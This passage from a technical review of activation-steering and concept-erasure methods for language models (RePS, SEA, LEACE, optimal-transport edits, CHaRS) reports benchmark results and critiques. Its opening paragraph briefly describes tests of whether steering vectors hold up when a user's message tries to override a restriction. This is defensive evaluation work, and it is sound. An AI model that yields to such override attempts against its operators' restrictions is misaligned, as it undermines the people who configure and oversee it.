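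They also used the vectors with a negative factor to keep a concept out of the answers. RePS did this better than likelihood training on both Gemma 3 models and slightly worse on Gemma 2, but an instruction in the prompt did best. When the user's message tried to override the restriction, the instruction became less effective with model size because larger models followed the user more readily. The vectors held up much better than the instruction on both Gemma 3 models, while on the Gemma 2 models their advantage depended on the layer. Against prompts containing many examples of the forbidden behaviour, the vector did about as well as an instruction placed after the user's message and much better than one placed before it.

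### What changes with the objective

The training objective affects how a vector fails when α is too large. In Wu, Yu and colleagues' samples, RePS vectors produced strings of recognisable phrases and likelihood-trained vectors produced repeated words, although the judge's fluency scores fell similarly for both. *PIVOT* (2026) trains preference-based vectors to steer a tutoring model and limits the vectors' length with a penalty and a hard cap. The share of replies that made the intended teaching move still peaked at moderate strengths, and relevance and fluency dropped sharply at higher ones.

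Steering vectors produced with different objectives can act through much the same parts of a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared an averaged vector, a likelihood-trained one and a preference-trained one for the same behaviour at the same layer. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet the connections between later components that carried each vector's effect overlapped by about 90%. The connections found for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, while a random set twice as large reproduced less than 10%. The study covers only one behaviour, and this comparison used two small models, so other behaviours may differ.

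### Editing only the prompt

All the vectors described so far act on every token, including those the model generates. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* argues that this disturbs generation too much at any strength, and that searching for a strength for each new vector takes a lot of compute and is fragile. Its prompt-only steering vector acts only on a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, a choice of positions taken from ReFT.

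The method trains the factor and the direction together, so that nobody has to choose α afterwards. The edit is still αv, and one update changes it by

Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

For training to stay stable, the entries of each of these terms should be about the same size at any model width d. With Adam, Δα and the entries of Δv are roughly as large as their learning rates, so the product of the two learning rates must not depend on d. One way to do this is to make the learning rate and starting value of α proportional to √d, and those of v proportional to 1/√d. At a width of 4,096, α might start at 64 and the entries of v at around 1/64.

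The theory predicts how the settings should scale but not their values, so a developer still has to search for them, though once per model and layer instead of once per concept. The loss can be the likelihood of example responses, which needs no contrasting data, or a preference loss like that of RePS, which needs pairs of contrasting responses. Reusing an existing steering vector won't work, because the best directions for prompt-only and full-sequence steering differ.

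Editing two tokens at the start of the prompt and two at the end worked best overall. Editing the whole prompt brought in the concept more strongly but made the answers worse. These are the AxBench scores with the preference loss:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RePS on every token | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| The same, with α trained | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
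| Prompt-only, with α trained | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

Training α made little difference to the two Gemma models, but it at least matched the older procedure and did not need a search for each vector. It helped more with the likelihood loss, raising the Qwen score from 0.798 to 0.919. Editing only the prompt raised that score further, to 1.049.

The larger benefit is to the model's other abilities. The next table shows the model's accuracy on a short version of GSM8K while it was steered towards an unrelated concept, averaged over 50 concepts.

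| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Prompt-only vector | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

Full-sequence vectors left the models almost unable to solve these problems. Prompt-only vectors did far less damage but still lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 percentage points, more than prompting did. Some loss may be unavoidable when a model has to mention casinos in a calculation.

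On the Gemma models, part of the prompt-only vector's advantage came from weaker steering. These prompts are about 1,000 tokens long, and editing only four tokens had less influence. On the 2B model, the prompt-only vector had a steering score of 0.39 on the same problems, compared with 0.70 for the full-sequence vector. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector also had the higher steering score, at 1.08 compared with 0.90. Full-sequence vectors at full strength were the most resistant to instructions to leave the concept out, so a developer who cares most about that resistance might accept their drawbacks.

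### From one example to none

Averaging needs many examples, but gradient descent can fit a vector to just one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* cites work by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) that does this for safety-relevant behaviours. The danger is that a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit one response in many ways, including by encoding its exact words. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that trained a separate vector for each target sentence and made the model reproduce those sentences almost perfectly. A vector trained on one example therefore needs testing on prompts quite unlike the one used to train it.

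Reinforcement learning removes the need for example responses. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) train on maths problems whose answers a program can check. They add one trainable vector after every layer, so they learn a set of directions, but each is still a constant. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each correct one earns a reward of 1. Training then makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the average for that problem and less likely if it is below. Computing a vector by averaging would require examples of good and bad reasoning, and someone would have to decide in advance what separates them.

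These are the GSM8K accuracies after training on GSM8K:

| Model | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The vectors came within seven points of full fine-tuning on every model. But the very large gains of the two general base models are misleading, because an answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a special box, and before this training a base model may solve a problem without doing so.

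A follow-up suggests that some of the improvement comes from how the model begins its answer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one vector at a time on Qwen2.5-Math 7B. A vector at the last layer alone closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word. Appending "To" to the prompt without any vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of that vector's gain. Vectors at earlier layers shifted the final activations in a different direction, so the choice of first word doesn't explain the effect of every vector. When the model sampled its answers, no single-layer vector matched a full set of vectors.

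The full sets of vectors sometimes worked on related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from vectors trained on it directly. But moving vectors from the maths version of the 7B model to the instruction-tuned version lowered accuracy.

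## Spectral editing of activations

Spectral editing of activations (SEA) finds an edit without gradient descent, so there is no loss, learning rate or number of epochs to choose. It records activations from a set of examples, factorises two matrices for each layer, and builds the edit from the resulting directions. SEA can keep or drop many directions at once, which also addresses the problem that a single direction may not be enough.

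*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced spectral editing of activations (SEA), which adapts an older method for removing unwanted information from the vectors that text classifiers use.

### Removing an attribute

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced the older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL). Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from vectors representing their short biographies. Each vector x also contains information about the person's gender, which the classifier should not use. SAL finds the directions along which x varies together with gender and removes them from x.

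Let z be a short vector that encodes the attribute. After subtracting the mean from both x and z, SAL averages their products over n examples to get the cross-covariance matrix:

Ω = (1/n) Σ xzᵀ

For any direction a in the space of x and any direction b in the space of z, aᵀΩb is the covariance between the coordinate of x along a and the coordinate of z along b. SVD ranks pairs of directions by this covariance. SAL takes the first k directions on the x side, u₁ to uₖ, and removes them:

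x → x − Σ (uⱼ·x)uⱼ

Most uses of SVD keep the leading directions and discard the rest as noise. SAL does the opposite.

If the attribute has two values and the data are centred, Ω has rank one, and its single direction runs along the line between the two group means. SAL then removes the direction that CAA would add.

Shao and colleagues tested SAL on 15,000 word vectors, half from words associated with "he" and half from words associated with "she". A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. Removing one direction did not change its accuracy, but removing two cut it to 50.2%, about chance. If the vectors had been centred, removing one direction should have made the group means equal, and no linear classifier can perfectly separate groups with equal means. The vectors were therefore probably not centred, and the first direction was probably mostly their overall average.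 This matters for SEA too, because its derivation also assumes centred activations.

Non-linear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL had removed 30 directions. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so a non-linear classifier can use any others that remain. Shao and colleagues also developed a kernel version of SAL to remove some of these.

In one test of SAL, a classifier predicted the sentiment of tweets in two dialects of English after training on data that strongly linked dialect with sentiment. The classifier recognised positive tweets more often in one dialect than in the other. Removing two directions with SAL cut this gap from 0.40 to 0.18 and left accuracy at 0.72. An earlier method, which repeatedly trains a classifier to predict the attribute and removes the direction it uses, cut the gap to 0.01 but lowered accuracy to 0.52, close to chance. The earlier method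 took 100 minutes to compute its projection, compared with 0.37 seconds for SAL.

These results depend on retraining the sentiment classifier on the edited vectors. Shao and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the original vectors often worked badly on the edited ones, though mixing in some of the original vector reduced the damage. This problem is harder to avoid when steering a language model, because the layers after the edit take the classifier's place and are not retrained.

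SAL also requires an attribute label for each example. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) relaxes this requirement by alternately guessing which attribute belongs to which example and recomputing the SVD from the guesses. The guesses can follow the task label instead of the attribute, and the method then removes information that the classifier needs.

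### From labels to example answers

SEA replaces the attribute labels with activations from good and bad answers. It builds the edit in four steps:

1. Collect n questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. Run the model on the question alone, on the question with the good answer, and on the question with the bad answer. At the last token of each text, record the output of the MLP in every layer to be edited. Call these vectors h, h⁺ and h⁻.
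2. For each layer, compute two cross-covariance matrices, Ω⁺ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁺)ᵀ and Ω⁻ = (1/n) Σ h(h⁻)ᵀ.
3. Take the SVD of each matrix. From Ω⁺, keep the directions of h that vary most with the good answers. From Ω⁻, drop the directions that vary most with the bad answers.
4. During inference, apply both projections to the MLP output at every token in the last L layers, add the two results together and rescale them.

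SEA uses a threshold K to set k, the number of directions that count as leading ones. It squares the singular values and finds the smallest k for which the first k squares add up to at least a fraction K of the total. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 0.1, the first square is 91.7% of the total and the first two together are 99.99%, so a threshold of 99% gives k = 2.

SEA needs no gradient training because SVD directly computes each direction as the exact solution to a maximisation problem. For 2,000 pairs of answers and 21 layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, the calculation took Qiu and colleagues 152 seconds, compared with 1,190 seconds to train LoRA on the same data. But, as with difference in means, the calculation doesn't check whether the edit makes good answers more likely. People still have to choose K and L by testing different values.

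### How the two projections combine

Let P be the projection onto the leading directions of Ω⁺, and let N be the projection onto the leading directions of Ω⁻. For an MLP output z, the positive projection gives Pz and the negative one gives z − Nz. Their sum is

z + Pz − Nz

SEA therefore adds a second copy of the part of z that varies with good answers and subtracts the part that varies with bad ones. The table shows the effect on different directions before the rescaling, assuming each direction lies entirely inside or entirely outside each leading subspace.

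| The direction varies strongly with | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Good answers only | 2 |
| Both good and bad answers | 1 |
| Neither | 1 |
| Bad answers only | 0 |

If the two matrices have the same leading directions, P equals N and SEA leaves z unchanged. For example, a direction that encodes the topic of the question probably varies with both kinds of answer, so the edit preserves it.

SEA can also only use differences in how activations vary from one question to the next, so it misses a constant offset between good and bad answers, which is what difference in means measures. Suppose the activation is always h + c for a good answer and h − c for a bad one, where c is a constant vector. Difference in means would find the direction of c. But a constant has no covariance with anything, so with centred data Ω⁺ and Ω⁻ would be identical and SEA would do nothing.

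### Rescaling over tokens

Adding the projections changes the size of the activations, so SEA restores each coordinate to its original overall size. Let s be the sum z + Pz − Nz. For coordinate i at token t, the final value is

sₜᵢ × √(Σ zₜᵢ²) / √(Σ sₜᵢ²)

where both sums run over all the tokens in the text.

For example, suppose a text has two tokens with MLP outputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), and both projections keep the direction (1, 1)/√2 and drop (1, −1)/√2. Each projection turns both outputs into (2, 2), so the sum is (4, 4) for each token. Across the two tokens, the squares of the first coordinate added up to 3² + 1² = 10 before the edit and add up to 4² + 4² = 32 after the projections are summed. The scaling factor is therefore √10/√32, or about 0.56. The second coordinate has the same factor, so both tokens end at about (2.24, 2.24). The edit has removed the difference between the tokens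 while keeping the overall size of each coordinate.

With only one token, the rescaling cancels everything in the edit except changes of sign. The token (3, 1) again becomes (4, 4) after the projections, but the scaling factors are now 3/4 and 1/4, which turn it back into (3, 1). The token (3, −1) becomes (2, 2) after the projections and (3, 1) after rescaling, so its second coordinate changes sign.

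This could weaken SEA when a model generates text. Models usually process the whole prompt in one pass, then new tokens one at a time. If the sums cover only the tokens in the current pass, the prompt receives the full edit, but each new token receives only sign changes. To avoid this, the added layer would have to store running totals for every coordinate. Qiu and colleagues' example code generates text with a standard library routine that processes new tokens one at a time by default, so the edit's strength during generation depends on whether the added layer keeps these totals.

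Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the model processes the question and a complete answer in a single pass. But the sums then include later tokens, so the edit at each token depends slightly on what comes after it. The two kinds of test may therefore evaluate somewhat different edits.

The rescaling also prevents a developer from storing linear SEA entirely in the weights. The projections act on MLP outputs, so multiplying the MLP's output matrix by I + P − N would give the same sum without an extra layer. But the scaling factors change with each text, so they would have to stay separate.

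### Truthfulness results

Qiu and colleagues computed the truthfulness projections from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs questions with factual and made-up answers, and tested them on TruthfulQA. This is a harder test than the one used for LoFiT, which was trained on TruthfulQA questions. However, they chose K and L by two-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat. MC2 is the share of probability the model assigns to correct answers, and the next column scores written answers on being both truthful and informative. DoLa compares predictions from different layers of the same model.

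| Method | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful and informative | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36.96 | 54.68 | 33.29 | 4.90 |
| SEA, 4 layers | 38.31 | 55.27 | 35.25 | 5.08 |
| SEA, 21 layers | 39.41 | 57.15 | 33.66 | 5.93 |
| ITI | 37.01 | 54.66 | – | 5.82 |
| DoLa | 32.97 | 60.84 | – | 5.60 |
| LoRA, 1,000 examples | 35.74 | 54.61 | 42.59 | 5.16 |

SEA had the best MC1 score, but DoLa did better on MC2, and LoRA did much better on written answers. LoRA's written answers scored about the same as SEA's on truthfulness, and almost all of their advantage came from being more informative. With 21 layers, SEA raised the truthfulness of written answers from 47.4 to 50.7 but made them slightly less informative, so the combined score barely changed.

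Qiu and colleagues report a 3.67% slowdown alongside the best MC1 score, but that slowdown is for the four-layer edit. The 21-layer edit took 21% longer than the unedited model, compared with 19% for ITI.

SEA raised MC1 slightly with only 25 pairs of answers, and the score generally rose as Qiu and colleagues added more pairs, up to 2,000.

They also removed or changed parts of the method:

| Version | MC1 |
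|---|---|
| Full SEA | 39.41 |
| Only the top three layers | 38.43 |
| No editing | 36.96 |
| Only the bottom three layers | 36.23 |
| Average of the two projections, without rescaling | 35.86 |
| Good and bad answers swapped | 35.13 |
| Negative projection only | 34.88 |
| Positive projection only | 26.56 |

Swapping the good and bad answers lowered MC1 by nearly two points, while the correct order raised it by two and a half. This is the best evidence that the projections contain information about truthfulness, rather than helping only by disturbing the model.

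Used alone, the positive projection seriously damages the model because it keeps only the leading directions. A cross-covariance matrix built from 2,000 examples has rank at most 2,000, so this projection deletes at least 2,096 of the model's 4,096 directions in each edited layer. In full SEA, the negative projection restores most of the deleted directions.

The test of averaging is weaker evidence for the benefit of rescaling than it appears. When P and N are similar, Pz and z − Nz add up to roughly z, so their average is roughly z/2. Averaging therefore halves much of the MLP output in every edited layer, which could harm the model even if rescaling each coordinate had no benefit of its own. Adding the projections without rescaling would have been a fairer comparison.

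The choice of token also mattered. Using the average activation over the whole text, or the activation at a random token, left MC1 at 36.96, the same score as without editing. Qiu and colleagues point out that the answers are much shorter than the prompts, so an average mostly reflects the prompt. Prompt tokens also can't attend to the answer that follows, so their activations are the same for good and bad answers.

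### A non-linear version for social bias

The second set of experiments used BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Each question describes two people and gives enough information to answer correctly. In one, Anne Jensen asks for cash payment because she is undocumented, while Juana Contreras fills in her tax form without trouble. The question is who is a citizen, and the model must choose one of the two names or "not known".

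Linear SEA raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on BBQ only from 43.0% to 43.8%. Qiu and colleagues thought the activations for biased and unbiased answers might not be linearly separable. They therefore applied a non-linear function φ to every entry of the activations, computed and applied the projections in the transformed space, and used an approximate inverse of φ to return to the original space.

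They tried three functions, and the best was the squared exponential:

φ(z) = exp(−z²/2α²)

It raised accuracy to 56.2%, compared with 48.1% for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and 46.6% for ELU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones.

The next table breaks down the answers. The last column is the share of stereotypical answers to questions whose correct answer goes against the stereotype.

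| Method | Right person | "Not known" | Wrong person | Stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 43.0 | 19.6 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| Linear SEA | 43.8 | 18.5 | 37.7 | 51.9 |
| Non-linear SEA | 56.2 | 8.1 | 35.7 | 42.6 |
| LoRA | 44.7 | 27.0 | 28.3 | 40.4 |

Most of the net gain from non-linear SEA came from fewer "not known" answers; the share naming the wrong person fell by less than two points. The edit reduced stereotypical answers by more than nine points, but LoRA reduced them further and chose the wrong person much less often. LoRA had lower accuracy because it answered "not known" more often, which is always wrong in this version of the test.

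The approximate inverse is a weak point. Even when φ has an exact inverse, the projections can produce values that φ cannot output. Tanh, for example, outputs only numbers between −1 and 1, so SEA has to replace a projected value of 1.3 with a number just below 1 before inverting it.

The squared exponential has a more basic problem, since it gives the same output for 2 and −2 and no inverse can recover the sign. The inverse that Qiu and colleagues print is

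−2α² log φ(z)

which equals z², not z. With α = 1, both 2 and −2 come back as 4. Rescaling can correct the overall size of a coordinate, but it can't restore the lost signs.

The function that loses the most information therefore produced the largest gain. Some of that gain could come from distorting the activations, for example by making "not known" less likely, rather than from the directions SEA selects. Applying φ and its approximate inverse without the projection would help separate the two effects, but Qiu and colleagues do not report such a test.

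### Other models and abilities

Both versions of SEA worked less consistently on other models. The table gives MC1 on TruthfulQA and accuracy on BBQ for six chat or instruction-tuned models.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Linear SEA | BBQ | Linear SEA | Non-linear SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.0 | 39.4 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 56.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 58.0 |
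| Gemma 2B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 34.3 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 48.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 56.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Linear SEA improved MC1 by 0.1 to 0.8 points on every model except the 7B Llama model, which amounts to one to seven more correct answers on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The non-linear version improved BBQ accuracy on every model, and its gain did not shrink steadily as model size increased. But it used different functions and settings for different models, including tanh for Llama 2 70B and ELU for Gemma 2B.

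Linear SEA did little damage to other abilities. Non-linear SEA did considerably more, as these scores for Llama 2 7B Chat show:

| Test | No editing | Linear, for truthfulness | Linear, for fairness | Non-linear, for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.78 | 57.08 | 57.78 | 51.93 |
| Natural Questions | 22.83 | 22.16 | 22.74 | 14.90 |
| GSM8K | 22.44 | 22.67 | 21.91 | 20.92 |
| MathQA | 31.69 | 31.36 | 31.62 | 30.05 |
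| MMLU | 46.45 | 46.75 | 46.35 | 45.30 |

Non-linear SEA lowered the model's score by 5.9 points on HellaSwag and by 7.9 points, about a third, on Natural Questions. Qiu and colleagues attribute this damage to the imperfect inverse. Changing too much of the network doesn't explain it, because the method edited only the top two layers. The linear fairness edit had small side effects, but that is not very impressive because it barely changed the behaviour it was meant to change.

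Some of the fairness gains carried over to another dataset, CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a similar sentence without the stereotype. A rate of 50% would mean no overall preference. Non-linear SEA lowered the rate from 64.2% to 58.0%, while linear SEA barely changed it (64.1%). For race and colour, the non-linear edit lowered the rate from 53.2% to 45.5%, which is slightly further from 50%. For age, the rate rose from 75.8% to 78.0%.

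SEA did not combine truthfulness and fairness well. When Qiu and colleagues pooled the examples for both goals and computed one pair of projections, the non-linear edit still scored 54.4% on BBQ, but the truthfulness gain disappeared, with MC1 at 36.8 for the joint linear edit and 37.1 for the joint non-linear one. The leading directions for the two goals may differ, and pooling lets the larger covariances dominate.

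### Later tests by other researchers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, compared SEA with other steering methods on a wider range of tasks. They computed the projections from half of TruthfulQA and tested written answers to the other half. The table gives the combined percentage score for truthfulness and informativeness.

| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 87.3 |
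| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 |

SEA improved the score by 17.4% on average, compared with 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for CAA. IDEEA, which chooses a different vector for each input, improved it about twice as much as SEA on average, though SEA did better on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

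The gain of more than 30 points on Llama 2 7B is far larger than any in the original experiments. Much of it came from a drop in refusals, from 36.5% of answers to 7.6%. Several differences in the set-up could also have contributed. Wang and colleagues used examples from the same dataset as the test, searched over more layers and used different judges. They also describe SEA as editing the residual stream, whereas the original edits MLP outputs. Changing the residual stream affects everything earlier layers have contributed, so it could be a considerably stronger edit.

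SEA did worse when the goal was to change an opinion or a social preference. When Llama 3 8B had to turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, it succeeded 12.0% of the time without steering, 12.4% with SEA, 36.6% with ITI and 45.6% with CAA. In a game about dividing money, SEA also did much less than ITI or CAA to make the model favour equal splits or the largest total payoff. The three methods reduced toxicity about equally, raising the share of safe responses from 74.0% to between 77.3% and 79.1%.

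The form of the edit may explain the weak results on political opinions. Linear SEA multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds no constant, so it can strengthen or weaken what is already present but can't add the same shift to every activation, as a difference-in-means vector does. That could be enough when the model already represents the correct answer but tends to choose another, but not when it has to express a view that the prompt gives it no reason to represent.

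## Other edits built from means, covariances and singular values

SEA builds its edit from how activations vary together, so it misses any constant offset between good and bad answers. Other methods include the means, use covariances differently, or apply SVD to another matrix. For all of these methods, there are rarely enough examples in practice to measure how activations vary across all their thousands of dimensions.

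### Erasing a concept

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) has the same goal as SAL, which is to remove information about a label from an activation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start by proving that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at the label if, and only if, every class has the same mean activation. Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the affine edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change:

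h → h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. W is a whitening matrix, which removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance, and W⁺ reverses it. P projects onto the whitened directions that vary with the label. If the label has only two values, there is one such direction, and the formula simplifies to

h → h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

where c is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE therefore moves each activation along the same line as activation addition, but by an amount that depends on the activation.

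With centred data, SAL also moves activations along c, but it ignores the correlations in Σ. Suppose activations have two entries with mean zero, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1. Suppose also that the classes differ only in the mean of the first entry. SAL sets the first entry to 0, while LEACE sets it equal to the second entry, which is the best linear prediction of the first. Both edits equalise the class means, but the mean squared change is 2 for SAL and 1 for LEACE.

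The difference is large in a real model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of LLaMA. The table shows how badly the model then predicted text, in bits per byte.

| Edit | 7B | 13B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
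| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 |

Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would score 2.90, and the models did worse than that after SAL. Part of the damage may come from the lack of a constant term in this version of SAL. LEACE also hurt the models a great deal, but much of that harm probably comes from losing the part-of-speech information itself.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If one class has values of −1 and 1 along some direction and the other has −3 and 3, the means are equal, but a non-linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by squaring the value. The layers after an edit are not linear either, so they could still use this kind of information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every non-linear classifier without destroying the activation, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

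Some linear scores also remain informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can rank one group above another even when their means are equal. If group A always scores 0, while group B scores 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, both means are 0, but a random member of B outscores a random member of A 75% of the time.

LEACE also equalises the means over the whole dataset, not within each part of it. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession. With a classifier trained on the edited data, this gap fell only from 0.198 to 0.158, possibly because men and women in the same profession still had different mean activations. SPLINCE, a later method that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, keeps LEACE's guarantee and preserves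 the covariance between the activations and the task label.

### Matching means and covariances

Erasure is not well suited to steering because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text might produce more toxic text, as Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) note in *Representation Surgery*. They instead map activations from the unwanted class onto the wanted one.

Let the unwanted class have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the wanted class μ′ and Σ′. Suppose the only requirement is that the edited activations have mean μ′. Their average shift must then be μ′ − μ. Any variation in the shift from one activation to the next adds to the mean squared change, so the smallest edit gives every activation the same shift:

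h → h + (μ′ − μ)

This is activation addition with a difference in means. The proof is a good reason to use this standard method, but only if the mean is all you care about.

Singh and colleagues then require the covariance to match as well. The smallest affine edit that does this is

h → μ′ + A(h − μ), where A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2)

Multiplying by A changes the covariance from Σ to AΣA, which equals Σ′. If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity and the edit is again a constant shift.

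In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. The table compares the two edits for an unwanted class with mean −2 and standard deviation 2, and a wanted class with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.

| Activation | Matching the mean | Matching mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −1 | 1 |
| −2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |

The formula comes from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving its mass as little as possible. It is the exact solution when both distributions are Gaussian.

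Singh and colleagues tested both edits on the biographies by moving men's representations towards women's. They used a small neural network to select which activations to edit, then trained a new profession classifier on the resulting representations. The table gives the gender gap, with accuracy in brackets.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.143 (78.6%) |
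| LEACE | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.133 (79.5%) |
| Mean | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.139 (79.7%) |
| Mean and covariance | 0.093 (78.5%) | 0.070 (66.0%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

Matching the covariance reduced the gap considerably more than matching the mean, but lowered accuracy by one to one and a half points. But when Singh and colleagues applied both edits to tweets in two dialects of English before classifying their sentiment, the edits reduced bias about equally.

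They also used the edits to make GPT-2 large less toxic, changing only those final-layer activations that were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. Using the mean alone cut the probability of toxic text from 25% to 16% and raised perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0. Using the covariance too cut the probability to 9% and raised perplexity to 30.7. DExperts, an earlier method that needs extra training, reached 2% with a perplexity of 27.2. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-2 is very old and the affine edits were not the best option even then.

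### Too few examples for a covariance

The affine formula assumes that Σ has full rank, which needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix measured from n examples has rank at most n − 1. With 500 examples and a width of 4,096, at least 3,597 directions appear to have no variance, so Σ^(−1/2) doesn't exist.

With somewhat more data, the formula can be computed but is still inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are 16,384 independent examples, four per dimension. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, implies that the variances measured along the estimated covariance matrix's principal directions would range from about 0.25 to 2.25. An edit that divides by these variances would mostly be correcting for sampling noise.

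Belrose and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting LEACE for LLaMA-7B on about 4.2 million tokens, or 1,024 per dimension. Singh and colleagues reduced the Llama 2 vectors to 768 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Steering datasets often have only a few hundred examples, so later methods simplify the covariance or drop it.

Activation Transport (AcT), from Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, treats each coordinate separately. It sorts the coordinate's values from the unwanted and wanted examples, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line to the pairs. The edit to each coordinate a is then

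a → (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β)

where ω and β are the line's slope and intercept, and λ runs from no edit at 0 to the full edit at 1. At a width of 4,096, AcT estimates 8,192 numbers per layer, compared with about 8.4 million for each full covariance matrix. It ignores correlations, though, so it can't match a change in spread along a direction that is tilted from the coordinate axes without also distorting other directions.

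AcT also fits its edits one layer at a time, applying the earlier edits before it measures activations at the next layer. Its follow-up, LinEAS, uses gradient descent to train the slopes and intercepts at all layers together, so that the edited activations match the desired distribution throughout the network. This gives the same kind of edit as RED, but trained with a different loss. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinEAS cut the toxicity of Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5 using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

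*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS) uses several means and no covariances. It divides each class into clusters and uses optimal transport to work out where each unwanted cluster should move. It then moves each activation by a weighted average of these shifts, with more weight on nearby clusters. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) report that this gives better control than a single vector on jailbreaking and toxicity tests.

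A later test found that CHaRS can be almost identical to adding a single vector. Makarov (2026) proves in *One Vector or Many?* that the average of the clusters' shifts, weighted by cluster size, always equals the difference in means. For example, if two equal clusters have shifts of (4, 0) and (0, 2), the difference in means is (2, 1), and any activation for which the two shifts are weighted equally moves by exactly (2, 1). With the default settings, the weights stayed close to the cluster sizes. In all eight comparisons of toxicity and perplexity, on two models with about two billion parameters, CHaRS was statistically equivalent to adding a difference in means at every layer.

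Makarov then used 32 clusters and made the weights much more selective. At high strength, toxicity was 37 to 39% lower than with a difference in means on Gemma and 51 to 61% lower on Granite, though perplexity was somewhat higher. But an almost constant edit built from the same clusters also gave 14 to 30% lower toxicity, so some of the gain may come from a better single vector.

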